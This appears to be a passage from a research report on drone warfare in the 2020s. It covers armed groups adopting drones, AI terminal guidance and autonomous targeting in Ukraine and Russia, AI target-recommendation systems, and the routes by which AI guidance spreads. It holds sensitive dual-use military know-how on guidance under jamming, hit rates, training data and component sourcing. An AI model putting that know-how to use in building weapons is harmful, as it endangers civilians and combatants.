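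The figures for Colombia show how rough these records are. The Guardian (2026) reports both ACLED's counts, given in the table, and those of the defence ministry, which recorded no attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The two counts for 2025 differ by a factor of two, but both sources show a sharp rise. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and by then almost all the major armed groups were believed to have militarised drones. Some of those groups are decades old. On Horowitz's measure, their age should have slowed their adoption of drones, as the IRA's age slowed its adoption of suicide bombing. Drones may be easier for an old organisation to adopt because they add to its existing methods without replacing them.

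Estimates for JNIM also differ. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cites ACLED's figure of at least 69 strikes since 2023, while The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) refers to more than 100 cases in three years across the Sahel, perhaps using a wider definition. ADF Magazine reports that analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, almost three times the 2024 total. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist movement in northern Mali, carried out more than half. *The world this wiki*, a digest of press reports, says that Tuareg insurgents in the same region appear to have used FPV drones to devastate a convoy of Russian mercenaries on June 13, 2025.

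Armed drones spread slowly even among Islamic State's affiliates. Its branches in Mozambique and Nigeria were scouting with drones by 2020, according to Lawfare. The Nigerian branch, ISWAP, began experimenting with armed drones in 2022 or 2023 and made its first attack with them in December 2024, eight years after Islamic State used them in Mosul. The Somali branch followed within months, while fighting Puntland's forces and American troops, according to GNET (2025). Any of these branches could have bought a quadcopter much earlier, but they lacked people who could turn it into a reliable weapon, as both theories would predict.

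Experienced operators can shorten that delay. On January 29, 2026, Islamic State fighters attacked the airport at Niamey, the capital of Niger, and some reports describe explosive drones. Serwat (2026) points out that fighters in the group's video speak Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, and suggests that experienced ISWAP operators may have come to help. If the reports are right, this would be the Sahel branch's first attack with explosive drones in Niger.

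State sponsors shorten the time further, as the Georgetown article predicted. The Houthis, whom Iran supplies, flew a drone more than 2,600 kilometres to hit Tel Aviv in July 2024. *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (The Independent, 2026) reports that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, get drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. The army gets its drones from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. Drone attacks in Sudan rose by 81 percent in 2025, and deaths from them rose by 600 percent. Myanmar's resistance built drones with much less help, using online instructions and parts from China.

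In October 2023, explosive-laden drones killed more than 89 people at a military graduation in the Syrian city of Homs. But a single successful attack, however deadly, is poor evidence that a group has acquired a lasting ability, and a plot is weaker evidence still. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, warn that domestic extremists are including drones in attack plans and taking inspiration from the battlefield.

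### What the fighting added

Hobby drones and their Chinese components would have become cheaper and easier to fly without any of these wars. Islamic State armed quadcopters in 2016, and Myanmar's fighters were posting footage of their drone flights from October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That invasion can't have inspired either group's first use of drones. Armed hobby drones already existed, so the war must have contributed something else.

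The clearest effect of combat is on sales between states. Loitering munitions had been on the market since the late 1980s, but CNAS finds that they attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. Sales of Turkey's TB2 drone followed a similar pattern. It gained a handful of buyers during four years of Turkish strikes on Kurdish fighters, then dozens after videos showed it being used to defeat a regular army. CNAS also credits Turkey's short delivery times, and its dataset can't separate their effect from that of combat. But fast delivery would have mattered little without orders to fill, so combat probably brought many of these purchases forward by several years.

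For small drones, the evidence is mostly about timing. The Gulf Clan, a Colombian gang, was smuggling with drones by 2016, but ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023 and 149 in 2025. The hardware had been available for most of a decade before attacks rose. JNIM's drone strikes began in the same period. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that African groups took up hobby drones later than Middle Eastern groups did, and describes the war in Ukraine as a source of inspiration and adapted technology. Schori Liang points to the chat groups and videos through which fighters on different continents exchange tactics.

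The surge after 2022 fits the idea that the war in Ukraine showed armed groups what cheap drones could do. But drones also improved and local conflicts intensified over the same years, and either might explain some of the rise. There is no comparison group, because any insurgent with a phone could watch the footage from Ukraine. A reasonable guess is that the war sped up the spread of drones among armed groups by a year or two and made attacks more frequent once that spread began. However, it is hard to rule out from these numbers that most of the increase would have happened anyway.

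## AI in the wars of the 2020s: what is used and how fast it changed

An FPV drone pilot depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one bringing video back. If the enemy jams either, the drone usually crashes or misses. Russia and Ukraine have both jammed heavily, so software that can finish an attack without a radio link has become valuable to both.

### Why jamming created a demand for guidance software

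CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in early 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable devices protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, the range of a drone's final approach. Larger systems disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to the commander of the country's drone forces.

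Drone pilots also lose control for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Hills and buildings block the signal, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late, so a pilot chasing a truck is steering by an old picture. Terminal guidance helps with these problems too, and armies would probably have wanted it even without much jamming, though jamming was the problem the enemy could keep making worse.

The American drone maker Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced enemies who did little jamming. The X2 could not change radio frequency in flight, and it failed in Ukraine in 2022. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a replacement that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

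Drones that fly deep into Russia have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. An industry source told CSIS that some of these drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite images.

### One attack and the choices in it

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight near Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Dozens of military units use its guided drone. In the test, a pilot steered the drone towards a car that an employee was driving and selected the car as the target. Once the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew to the car by itself. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, finding the target again in each new camera image and correcting the drone's course.

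If jamming cuts the link a second after the drone locks onto a vehicle, the drone carries on, and the pilot can no longer call off the attack if the driver turns out to be a civilian. If the link survives, some systems let the pilot make small corrections on the way in, for example towards the weaker side of a tank. In both cases a person decides where to send the drone and which vehicle to hit, but has to commit a few seconds earlier than in a manual attack.

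More autonomy would take these decisions away one at a time. Many drones already carry automatic target recognition, software that finds and labels objects in the camera image. If the software only marks vehicles on a screen, the pilot still chooses which to attack. If the drone may attack whatever the software finds, people choose only the area, time and kinds of target. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told CSIS that he hopes pilots will eventually just launch a drone and mark a point on a map. The head of his test team told NPR that humans select the target for now, though outsiders cannot check the company's claim.

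By early 2025, automation had not removed much human work from the longest missions. CSIS's sources credit the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, with up to four in five of the successful strikes on Russian refineries. It could fly parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly handled the final approach. One operator received a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission that set out the flight minute by minute.

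### Hit rates and cost

CSIS reports that guidance software raises the success rate of drone strikes from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. Those figures come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, and some of the people interviewed sell the software. A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within what operators call a "reasonable" radius of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

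The gain from automation depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. If the software succeeds 75 percent of the time whoever is flying, it multiplies an ordinary pilot's success rate by five or more but only about doubles an expert's. Pilot skill would then matter less than in Matlack and Gill's estimate, which attributes up to 80 percent of a mission's success to it. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

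If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones needed per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. Student-built drones cost $350 each in 2023. Adding $100 for guidance, the top of the range The Fourth Law gives for its module, brings the total to $450 per drone.

| Pilot and drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drone cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | 15% | 6.7 | about $2,300 |
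| Expert pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | about $875 |
| Any pilot, with guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $600 |

This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the cost of crews, explosives and the better cameras some drones need to use the software. But it fits CSIS's report that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target where crews used to need eight or nine. No measurement supports Azhnyuk's remark to NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective."

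AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Later reports describe wider use but seldom give totals.

### From combat footage to a new model

Recognition software learns from examples, and Ukraine has far more of them than any army at peace. According to CSIS, Ukrainian military systems receive tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day. Most of this data can't be used for training until people have labelled it.

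Volunteers began the work in 2022 and later became a defence ministry team called Avengers. They collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads, marked the Russian vehicles in it by hand, and trained software to recognise them. Then Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their columns stopped using those roads, and the software lost most of its value. The team started again with drone footage, in which vehicles appear smaller and from every angle.

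Since then the process has run in a loop. Volunteers, companies and officials label new footage according to common rules, covering details such as season and image resolution. Developers train small models, each for a particular kind of camera or target, because these have proved more accurate than one large model and run on cheap chips. The team tests them on images kept out of the training data, including some of tanks that are camouflaged or hidden in bushes. Soldiers use the new version, the enemy changes its paint or decoys, and footage of the changes goes back to the labellers. Vetted companies can also train their own models on selected footage inside the ministry's system without receiving the raw data.

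The clearest figure for how long an update takes comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that covers about 20,000 square kilometres and identifies aircraft, missiles and drones by sound. When a new type of drone appears, its developers need about a week to record enough examples to retrain the software, and they then update every station remotely. For camera-based systems, CSIS says only that engineers retrain the software often.

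A software correction can reach the front much faster than a change to the aircraft. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, needs from several weeks to a month to fit its recognition module to a new type of drone. Slower hardware changes are to be expected, because Ukrainian drone makers have to weigh updating a drone model against keeping its production line running.

### From assisted aiming to drones that choose

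CSIS concluded in early 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. It defined autonomy strictly, as the ability to pursue a goal in complex and unpredictable conditions with little or no supervision. A drone that attacks any vehicle in a given field might not meet that definition but still count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. Ukraine had no official definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons, and its soldiers often called any unmanned system autonomous.

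Ukraine may already have tested such a weapon by then. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which summarises English-language reports, describes a single test by the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center. According to the company's chief executive, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Pilots then sent other drones to look and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyi, whose company sells drones, inferred the cause of death from this aftermath. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, written for the Swiss site Watson, dates the test to two years before it became public in June 2026, which would put it several months before CSIS's report. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous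 systems.

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that Ukrainian investigators gave The New York Times. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of a group of about six was transmitting. The wreckage contained small commercial computers made by Nvidia, which cost a few hundred dollars. Their contents were unencrypted, and investigators reported finding stored terrain images and code for the kinds of target the drones had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator sent each drone towards a place, such as the petrol station, and that the drone then selected a target there, such as a propane tank.

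The Times's reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The label "fully autonomous" is also debatable. If an operator chose the petrol station and the software only decided which part to hit, the weapon was close to terminal guidance. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank or fuel truck it came across, it was an autonomous weapon. The reported code is evidence for the second reading, but not proof.

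In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, Dubow (2026) treats the attack as the first of its kind. If Kokhanovskyi's account is true, there was an earlier one, and the disputed use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya would be earlier still.

| Date | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Volunteers train software to spot Russian vehicles from road cameras | Ukrainian officials and developers |
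| 2023 | A Russian drone maker discusses guidance for FPV drones with an AI team | Ukrainian researchers |
| 2024 | Ukraine begins buying 10,000 drones with AI features | CSIS |
| About mid-2024 | One-off test of Ukrainian drones that choose their own targets | The manufacturer, in 2026 |
| December 2024 | First assault using only robots, near Kharkiv, with people steering them remotely | CSIS |
| March 2026 | A Ukrainian brigade describes drones that can lock on and attack with or without a pilot | The brigade |
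| May 2026 | Russia starts testing autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia | Ukrainian officials |
| July 2026 | The petrol station attack; Ukraine discloses its own tests in Crimea | Ukrainian investigators; a former defence minister |
| December 2026 | Russia attacks Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance | Ukrainian press |

According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the brigade in the March entry is Khartiia, and its drones come from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

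Observers still described autonomous weapons as the exception after the Zaporizhzhia attack. In late September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by them "has not yet arrived", though she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands could operate at once within a few years. The same month, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but can't yet fully replace an operator. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

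Reports from the last weeks of 2026 go further. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian developers, says Russia already uses drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with an operator. Its claims about weapons that search for and choose their own targets rely on Ukrainian intelligence. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarises a Financial Times report that Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets.

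Accurate strikes on a city don't prove that software chose the targets. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) attributes precise strikes on Kyiv to cameras mounted on long-range drones and to mesh networks, in which drones relay radio signals. A working video link would let a person pick the building. Russian engineers are also improving navigation in other ways. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes Ukrainian researchers examining a device, found in a Russian Geran drone, that measures the Earth's magnetic field.

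By December 2026, terminal guidance was in regular use on both sides. Both had probably also attacked in trials with weapons that choose their own targets, and Russia had perhaps also used such weapons in its raids on Kyiv. Most of the public evidence about Russia comes from Ukrainian officials, who have good access to wreckage but also a strong interest in obtaining foreign air defence supplies.

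### Failures

Both armies use inflatable tanks, dummy guns and elaborate camouflage, which fool software as well as people. CSIS reports that AI can pick out decoys the human eye misses, but that decoys also confuse the algorithms. Both can be true, because software that has learned to recognize one kind of decoy may fail on another. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make the cameras less effective, and software loses track of fast-moving targets.

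Correctly identifying an object does not by itself make a strike on it lawful or sensible. ZIR System's software can identify infantry, armoured vehicles and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans, presumably because soldiers drive them. It cannot tell who is inside a vehicle. A pilot may not know either, but can at least notice signs of civilians, such as a child's bicycle on the roof or a crowd waiting for bread.

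The Zaporizhzhia attack may have been a failure. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian wire report based on the same investigation, says that the drone crashed into a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and that its wreckage killed the three people. Some of the other drones did not explode.

Jamming can also make an autonomous drone more dangerous to bystanders. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelenskyy, told the Financial Times that the standard program makes a jammed drone keep looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while a different program makes it strike wherever it is. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that jamming can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them, and that Ukraine has to import every missile that works against them.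 Pushing such a drone off course may therefore only move the explosion to another building. On December 3 a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people, though it isn't clear whether jamming had diverted it.

Russia may also be using Kyiv as a test range. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, cited by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones launched at the city in daylight within 48 hours. He argues that Russia flies by day, when its drones are less effective, to calibrate optical guidance and to collect the footage of the results that residents post online. Daylight does suit cameras, but Russia has other reasons to attack a capital by day. Skuratov's summary of the Financial Times report also quotes analysts who see Russia as more willing to take risks and shifting towards striking civilians after a lack of progress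 at the front.

### Software that proposes targets

AI decision support is used on a larger scale than autonomous weapons. Some systems only sort information. Ukraine's VEZHA system shows commanders live drone video and uses AI to put the feeds with the most activity first, but people still do most of the work of identifying and recording what appears in them. Griselda, another Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian calls and extracts names and places. Its founder estimates, according to CSIS, that it cuts human labour by 99 percent.

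Israel's systems in Gaza propose whom and what to attack, as well as sorting intelligence. One, called the Gospel, recommends buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that a system of this kind had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. The Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported in April 2024, citing six intelligence officers, that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

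The Israeli army disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The two sides mainly disagree about how people treated the software's output, and only internal records could settle that. Nobody outside the army can say how many of those killed in Gaza would have been targets without the software.

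The main American system is Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and suggests targets. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg that such software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2, 2024. Bloomberg also reported that in army exercises Maven was faster than soldiers but less accurate. Soldiers recognised tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow.

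The US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026 used these tools on a much larger scale. Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, had proposed and ranked hundreds of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI helped staff sift data in seconds and that people would always make the final decision on what to hit. Critics doubt that staff can review targets properly at that rate. The sharpest dispute concerns a strike that hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed outdated target data, which leaves open whether software passed on the old data.

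The pace of strikes is poor evidence of how much AI contributed, because an air force that has planned a campaign for months can hit many targets on the first day with or without AI, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A better measure would be the time staff took to prepare each target, but armies rarely publish that.

### How much came from the war

Most of the parts are civilian. Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 so that consumer drones could film athletes. Azhnyuk previously sold cameras that let owners watch their pets and throw them treats. The speech company that helped Zvook classify sounds had made artificial voices for Hollywood. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision software, and both sides use commercial chips. Kryzhanivska cites reports that Russian guidance systems run on widely available computers, one of which costs about $100.

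Russia's experience suggests that advanced AI research is not the bottleneck in building drones that pick their own targets. Russia lags well behind the United States and China in AI, yet Ukrainian evidence indicates that it built such drones within about three years of the first reported talks between a drone maker and an AI team. Civilian language models may also have begun to help. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that Russian operators have handed entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents.

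Some of the ideas come from earlier military work. Molfar and AIN point out that in the 1980s American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by matching camera images to stored pictures. The price has fallen since then, and phones and games did more than any war to make small, powerful processors cheap.

Consumer drones could follow a moving person by 2014, but before the 2022 invasion no army had put that ability into large numbers of cheap weapons. By 2024 Ukraine was buying such weapons by the thousand. The war supplied footage, jamming to test against, and customers, much as the Second World War supplied factories and orders for penicillin more than a decade after its discovery. Chips and vision software also improved between 2014 and 2022, so part of the delay was technical. A fair guess is that civilian work supplied most of what the software can do, and that the war brought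 it to the front some three to five years earlier than peacetime buying would have.

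## How AI guidance can reach other states and armed groups

Civilian engineers did most of the work behind AI guidance, so Russia and Ukraine can't stop it from spreading by guarding one secret. To work in battle, AI guidance needs an airframe, a small computer, a trained recognition model, combat images to train it on, engineers who can fit the software to the aircraft, crews, and an organisation that updates all of this as the enemy adapts. Other forces lack the full set, and missing even one part may leave them with nothing useful.

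| Part | How easily it moves | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Very easily, as hobby parts that mostly come from China | Customs checks and little else |
| Chip | Easily, in commercial computers costing a few hundred dollars or less | Sanctions, which raise the price and slow delivery |
| Trained model | Very easily, because it is a file | Secrecy, and targets that look different elsewhere |
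| Combat data | Only with the owner's permission | Few armies have it, and they guard it |
| Software integration | Slowly, with the engineers who do it | Each type of aircraft needs its own work |
| Trained crews | Slowly, by teaching | Time, though guidance shortens the training |
| Organisation | Hardly at all | Budgets, habits and peacetime rules |

A trained model is hard to make well but very easy to copy, and the ones Ukraine uses are small enough to fit on a memory card. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that these models have millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models.

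In Ukraine, volunteers, companies and front-line units work together to keep such models up to date. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, that peacetime armies can borrow parts of this system, such as putting engineers alongside units, but can't reproduce it without a comparable war. If so, most states will own guided drones well before they can keep the software up to date.

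### Buying a finished drone

The easiest way to get AI guidance is to buy a drone with the software already installed. At the Dubai Airshow in 2025, the Russian manufacturer ZALA showed an export version of its Lancet loitering munition, which flies for up to 50 minutes. It works with a reconnaissance drone whose software detects, identifies and tracks targets. Ruzic reports a Russian claim that Lancets hit 77.7 percent of the time. Buyers can also consult open-source trackers, which had documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, but these rely largely on videos that Russians chose to publish, which seldom show misses.

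A buyer of such a drone gets the model without its training data, and needs the seller's help when the model stops working. Ruzic notes that German contractors now send software updates directly to Ukraine in response to combat reports. A customer fighting a different enemy elsewhere might wait much longer for updates.

Foreign companies also gain experience by testing their products in the war. In July 2025 Ukraine started "Test in Ukraine", which invites Western manufacturers to try their weapons at the front. The Bumblebee, an Eric Schmidt-funded drone that can finish an attack by itself, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025 and has flown thousands since. A firm with that record can sell the tested weapon to its own government, and its engineers take home what they learned.

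### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has decided to share some of its combat data, probably the scarcest of the seven parts, much as Britain shared the magnetron. In January 2026 it opened the Dataroom, built with the American software company Palantir. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes it as a secure environment where Ukrainian firms can train and check their algorithms. In March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, extended the offer to allies. Ukraine hopes to get better models sooner and to keep its allies' interest and money, according to *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (Hunder, 2026).

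Britain became the first foreign partner on August 24. In *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, the UK government describes access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform that grew out of the defence ministry team that trained the first recognition software. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence companies may train models there, but the data must stay inside Ukraine's protected system.

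Under this arrangement, Ukraine keeps the pictures. But a model trained on them contains much of their useful information, and once that model is in a British product, Ukraine will find it hard to control who gets it next. The British announcement sets out no limits on resale.

One of Britain's first projects turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases from protesters and spies. Another explores low-power AI chips for future drones and robots. Neither has much to do with guiding drones. A defence source said Britain may also use the Ukrainian data for decision support (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine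 to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). A buyer would also need to know how often the systems raise false alarms.

Some footage is reaching foreign developers commercially. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models for drone swarms on 500,000 hours of drone video from the war in Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). The video's value depends on how much of it people have labelled.

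### Exchange among Russia, Iran, North Korea and China

After the 2022 invasion, Iran sold Russia the technology for its Shahed drone in a deal worth $1.7 billion. Russian engineers have since fitted some versions with jet engines, cameras, better protection against jamming, or AI computers. Iran also kept supplying technology. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026) reports that it provided the basis for the jet-powered model.

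In March 2026, when Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, Western officials began to say that Russia, which had earlier received drones from Iran, was now sending drones to Iran. Long War Journal's *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of shipments due to finish by the end of that month. An American official told the Associated Press that the shipments might include versions that use AI to fly without a signal, but that nobody knew which versions Russia was sending. A European official expected only a small number, perhaps as a gesture to Tehran. The Kremlin's spokesman called the reports false.

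Iran has a plausible motive for accepting Russian drones. In RUSI's *Russia sending drones to Iran, western intelligence says* (2026), the researcher Antonio Giustozzi says that Iran has enough drones and is looking for better ones. Russia has a weaker motive for sending them, because every drone it gives away is one it can't launch at Ukraine, but it can share advice without giving up any drones. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Helping Iran With ‘Advanced Drone Tactics’* (2026), a Western intelligence official told CNN that Russia was passing on targeting strategies it had used in Ukraine. The officials behind these reports are anonymous and work for governments hostile to both countries, but they agree much more about advice and components than about AI-guided drones.

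North Korea began sending soldiers to fight for Russia in late 2024. More than 10,000 went, and they faced large numbers of Ukrainian FPV drones. In March 2025, North Korean state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. State media had a strong incentive to exaggerate, and nobody outside the country has examined the drones.

China supplies drone parts that Ukraine still relies on, and it has shown that a country at peace can build some of its own training data. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Photographs of a rival's ships are easy to find, but they do not show how the ships will look through smoke or with decoys nearby.

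### Wrecks, returning soldiers and public software

American engineers developed the LUCAS drone by copying a captured Iranian Shahed. *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Iran claimed to have shot down one LUCAS in July and another over Bandar Abbas in October. Iranian state television published a photograph of the alleged wreckage, but the United States has not confirmed the loss. Iran would learn little from the airframe but might learn something from the electronics.

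Russian specialists have examined captured Bumblebees and, according to Ruzic, praised the quality of their components. Ukraine gives its partners digital access to information about captured Russian weapons through TrophyLab, a service launched in June 2026 (Nordmo, 2026, *Får digital tilgang til russisk våpenteknologi*).

Captured software could be easier to copy than captured hardware. A German engineer who took apart a British radar in the Second World War still had to work out how to manufacture it. The computers in the drones from Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted, so whoever recovers one might be able to copy the whole model. But a model from a Russian drone has learned to recognise Ukrainian targets, which makes it less useful to anyone except Russia.

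Returning fighters mainly bring back flying skills. North Korea's soldiers are the largest group of foreigners to have learned about drones in the war in Ukraine. In July 2025, press reports said that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether men linked to Mexican cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly FPV drones. Because guidance software makes a pilot's skill matter less, an engineer who had kept that software working at the front would be much more useful to an armed group than a pilot, but also much harder to recruit.

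Public software gives limited help to groups without such an engineer. Schori Liang reports that Ukrainian units use code they find online and hobbyist computers. Language models may also help. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified Russian developers who had used its model to write software for an autonomous swarm of strike drones. A company that runs its own model can at least notice such use, but nobody monitors models that people run on their own machines.

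### Chip controls and their leaks

Since October 2022 the United States has used performance limits to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Drones don't need those chips. Ukraine runs its models on the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras. Gupta and Reddie calculate that the Orin is about one-fourteenth as powerful as the H200, a data-centre chip that the Trump administration approved for sale to selected Chinese customers in December 2025. They argue that such controls give false reassurance because they don't block cheaper ways of building AI weapons.

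That objection is right about drones, but it is a weaker argument against the controls as a whole, because they also cover systems that need far more computing power than a drone can carry, such as large military models that sift intelligence.

Separate sanctions ban the sale of most advanced electronics to Russia, and these do cover drone computers, but some still get through. Ruzic reports that Lancets carry smuggled Jetsons, and the drones from Zaporizhzhia also contained Nvidia computers. He nevertheless finds that interrupting the supply of Western components disrupts Russian production and lowers its quality. A shortage will affect a factory that builds thousands of drones a month, but an armed group that wants thirty computers can buy them from a hobby shop, so chip controls will probably do least against the smallest users.

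### Software trained for another war

Ukraine's first recognition software lost most of its value when Russian columns stopped using the roads it had been trained to monitor. The change is bigger when software is used on another continent, where the vehicles, terrain and light are different.

How often a targeting program is right also depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of army trucks and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. On a front-line road where half the trucks are military, about 98 percent of its flags are correct. On a road in the Sahel where one truck in a hundred is military, only about 31 percent are correct, and the rest fall on civilians such as traders and farmers. Terminal guidance partly avoids this problem because a pilot chooses the truck, a safeguard missing from weapons that choose their own targets.

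Software also goes out of date. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said that the Ukrainian factories she visited were revising their drones every two weeks, while American officials were discussing a six-month schedule. Anyone who copies a drone from published footage will likely get one that the enemy already knows how to stop. Secrecy adds to the delay because the newest software doesn't appear in videos.

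Fibre-optic control competes with AI guidance. A fibre-optic FPV drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. Russian forces began using such drones in 2024, and the drones reached Lebanon about two years later. Stracquadanio (2026), in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*, reports that the first video of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese group, hitting an Israeli tank with such a drone dates from late March 2026. A military expert close to the group says each drone costs $300 to $400.

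By mid-August Hezbollah had claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones since March, and fibre-optic drones had become its main weapon against Israeli troops. Israel had tried more than 100 countermeasures without ending the threat, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026). A group that can defeat jamming with fibre-optic cable has less reason to develop software that recognises targets. But the cable limits range and can snag or break, so demand for AI guidance will not disappear.

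### Three kinds of user

A state, an armed group with a state sponsor and a group without one face different obstacles.

| | State buyer | State-backed group | Unsponsored group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Britain | Hezbollah | JNIM, ISWAP |
| Easiest source | Finished drones and licensed data | Parts and training from its sponsor | Hobby drones, online code and advice |
| Main obstacle | Slow procurement and little recent combat experience | What the sponsor is willing to hand over | Too few engineers |
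| Progress by late 2026 | Development and trials | Regular fibre-optic attacks | Radio-controlled drones, many with improvised explosives |

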